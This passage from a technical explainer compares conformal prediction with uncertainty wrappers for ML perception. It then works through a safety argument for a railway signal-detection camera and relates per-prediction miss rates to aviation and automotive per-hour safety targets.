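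An independent test is better evidence of coverage than conformal prediction is. But someone has to choose the threshold before that test, and conformal prediction sets it by a rule with known statistical behaviour, which is easier to defend than tuning it by hand. Conformal prediction is therefore easier to justify as a way of designing the component than as proof that the component is safe.

### Uncertainty wrappers

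Like conformal prediction, an uncertainty wrapper adds a statistical guarantee to a finished model. It keeps the model's single answer and attaches an upper limit on the probability that this answer is wrong. Developers list factors that make errors more likely, such as darkness or rain on the lens. A decision tree uses these factors to divide held-out examples into groups with different error rates, and the wrapper computes a Clopper–Pearson limit for each group.

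Suppose a network misreads none of 600 signals on clear days and 8 of 200 at night. At 95% confidence, the upper limits on the error rate are 0.5% and 7.1%. For the next signal at night, the wrapper outputs "red, with at most a 7.1% chance of error", whereas a conformal classifier might output "red or yellow". A separate part of the wrapper estimates how likely the input is to come from outside the conditions the system was built for.

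| | Conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| What the user fixes | The tolerated miss rate | The confidence in each limit |
| What varies with the input | The size of the set | The stated chance of error |
| Output | All answers that remain plausible | One answer and a limit on its error |
| Suitable use | A controller that can prepare for several possibilities | A controller that must act on one answer or reject it |

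In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared conformal prediction with uncertainty wrappers. Wrappers gave more reliable error estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, a combination of the two methods adapted best to each input and had the most even coverage. This result is plausible because the combination can use information about conditions such as rain and darkness, which calibration with a single threshold ignores. Kläs helped develop uncertainty wrappers, however, so a test by another group would be useful.

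Like coverage, a wrapper's limit is an average over a group of inputs, and it can fail if service data differ from the held-out data. A limit of 0.5% for clear days may not hold on a day with low sun if the developers did not list low sun as a factor.

For the railway camera, the choice depends on how the output is used. If the cab display can show only one colour, a wrapper can withhold answers that are too uncertain. An automatic brake can use a prediction set, because it can treat any set that includes "red" as a red signal.

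### A safety argument for the signal camera

Suppose the camera is meant to stop a train at red signals when the driver does not. On the approach to each signal, there is a last point from which the train can still stop in time. Just before that point, the system combines its recent frames into one set of possible colours and brakes if the set includes red. The system uses a map of signal locations, and if the detector draws no box at a mapped signal, the set includes every colour.

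The top claim follows the white paper's condition that the train must be at least as safe as current operation: *on the listed lines and in the listed conditions, trains with the system pass red signals no more often than trains do today.*

The conformal result supporting it could be that, in each listed condition, the prediction set includes red on at least 99% of approaches to a red signal, with 95% confidence. Engineers would calibrate only on approaches to red signals and count each approach as one example.

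The table gives the other evidence this argument needs. Any finding in the last column would defeat the claim beside it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The calibration approaches represent service | A random sample of journeys covering the listed lines, seasons and cameras | A miss rate clearly above 1% on a line or camera left out of calibration |
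| The labels are correct | The signalling system's own record of each colour, with a sample checked by people | A labelling error rate close to 1%, or clocks that disagree about when a signal changed |
| The calibration set is large enough | At least 299 independent approaches in each condition | Misses that cluster at the same signals or on the same days |
| The conditions match the hazards | A hazard analysis, with a clock and weather stations to identify the condition | A condition missing from the list, such as low sun, in which coverage falls below 99% |
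| Monitoring will detect a change | Comparison of every set with the signalling record after each journey | A trial in which engineers misalign a camera and no alarm follows |
| The train can cope with large sets | Trials that count braking at signals that were not red | So much needless braking that drivers switch the system off |

The number of approaches needed depends on whether the developers claim 95% confidence for each of the three conditions alone or for all three together. The first claim needs 299 approaches in each condition. The second needs at least 408 in each, or 1,224 in total, after a Bonferroni correction. A railway would also have to find that many red signals in fog, at enough different places and on enough different days for the approaches to count as independent.

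Labels are easier to obtain than in most perception work, because what the signals were showing is known without looking at the images. This also makes monitoring practical, since an assessor could run a conformal test martingale on the comparison between predicted and actual signal states after each journey.

Large prediction sets can make the system unusable even when coverage is perfect. If the network cannot tell red from yellow in fog, the calibrated threshold will put red into nearly every foggy set, and the train will brake at nearly every signal in fog. The safety case needs a second requirement that limits needless braking, for example to one in 1,000 signals that are not red. If no threshold satisfies both requirements, the developers must use a better network or remove fog from the listed conditions.

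A train passes a red signal only if both the driver and the system fail, so the top claim depends on drivers as well as on the system's 99% coverage. Suppose drivers today miss one red signal in 10,000. If they keep that record and the system misses 1% of red signals independently, both fail at one red signal in a million. But drivers may pay less attention once they trust the brake. If they begin to miss one red signal in 50, both fail at one in 5,000, twice the present rate. With these invented figures, the top claim is false if drivers miss more than one red signal in 100. The conformal result does not measure how often drivers miss signals, so the developers would have to study drivers who use the system.

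The two failures may also have a common cause, such as fog, which hides a signal from both the driver and the camera. The calculation must use the driver's error rate on the signals that the camera misses, which is probably higher than the driver's overall rate.

### A 1% miss rate and targets per hour

Regulators set numerical safety targets in different units. For large aeroplanes, the accepted probability limits per flight hour are about one in a billion for catastrophic failure conditions, one in ten million for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 for major ones.

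Coverage, in contrast, is a probability per prediction. To compare the two, an engineer needs to know how often the system makes a prediction that matters. Suppose a landing system must find the runway once per two-hour flight and misses it 1% of the time. That is 0.005 misses per flight hour. The table shows how many of these misses the aircraft's other safeguards could let through.

| Severity if nothing catches the miss | Limit per flight hour | Misses that other safeguards may let through |
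|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 million |

The gap is large for the levels that the joint standard will cover at first, though a second system might fill it. The gap is far larger for a catastrophic condition, and calibration alone cannot close it, because showing a miss rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence would require about three billion examples. This limit applies to all statistical testing, not only to conformal prediction. Demonstrating the catastrophic target by flying would require about three billion flight hours without a failure.

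Some differences remain after the units are converted. At its strictest level, ISO 26262 limits some failures in cars to fewer than one per 100 million hours, but that figure applies to random hardware faults, such as a memory chip that breaks. Neither aviation nor the car industry normally assigns a failure rate to software. Software errors are systematic, so the same input produces the same error every time, and the standards control them by requiring rigorous development. A network's misses are systematic too. If glare at one signal misleads the network every evening in October, the 1% probability describes how often the train meets such a situation, not how often a part breaks.

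A miss also differs from a failure, because isolated misses may do no harm. At ten frames a second, 99% coverage means an average of 360 misses an hour, but comparing that number with an hourly failure target would exaggerate the danger. The calculation has to start from misses that last long enough to change what the vehicle does.

The other safeguards must be reliable and must fail independently of the camera. A second camera of the same type adds little, because fog that causes the first to fail will cause the second to fail too. If a backup fails on only one landing in 500 overall, but on one in ten of the landings where the camera misses the runway, the combined failure rate is one in 2,000 per flight hour, 50 times the limit for a major condition.

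Measuring that conditional rate directly takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the backup fails in at most one in 500 camera misses, engineers would have to observe 1,497 misses without a backup failure. At a miss rate of 1%, that takes about 150,000 landings. If they have a physical reason to expect independence, they can test the backup on ordinary landings instead, and about 1,500 are enough. For example, fog is unlikely to disable a radio landing beam along with the camera, because it barely affects radio waves. Other causes, such as a power failure, could still disable both systems, and all shared causes together must account for no more than one camera miss in 500.
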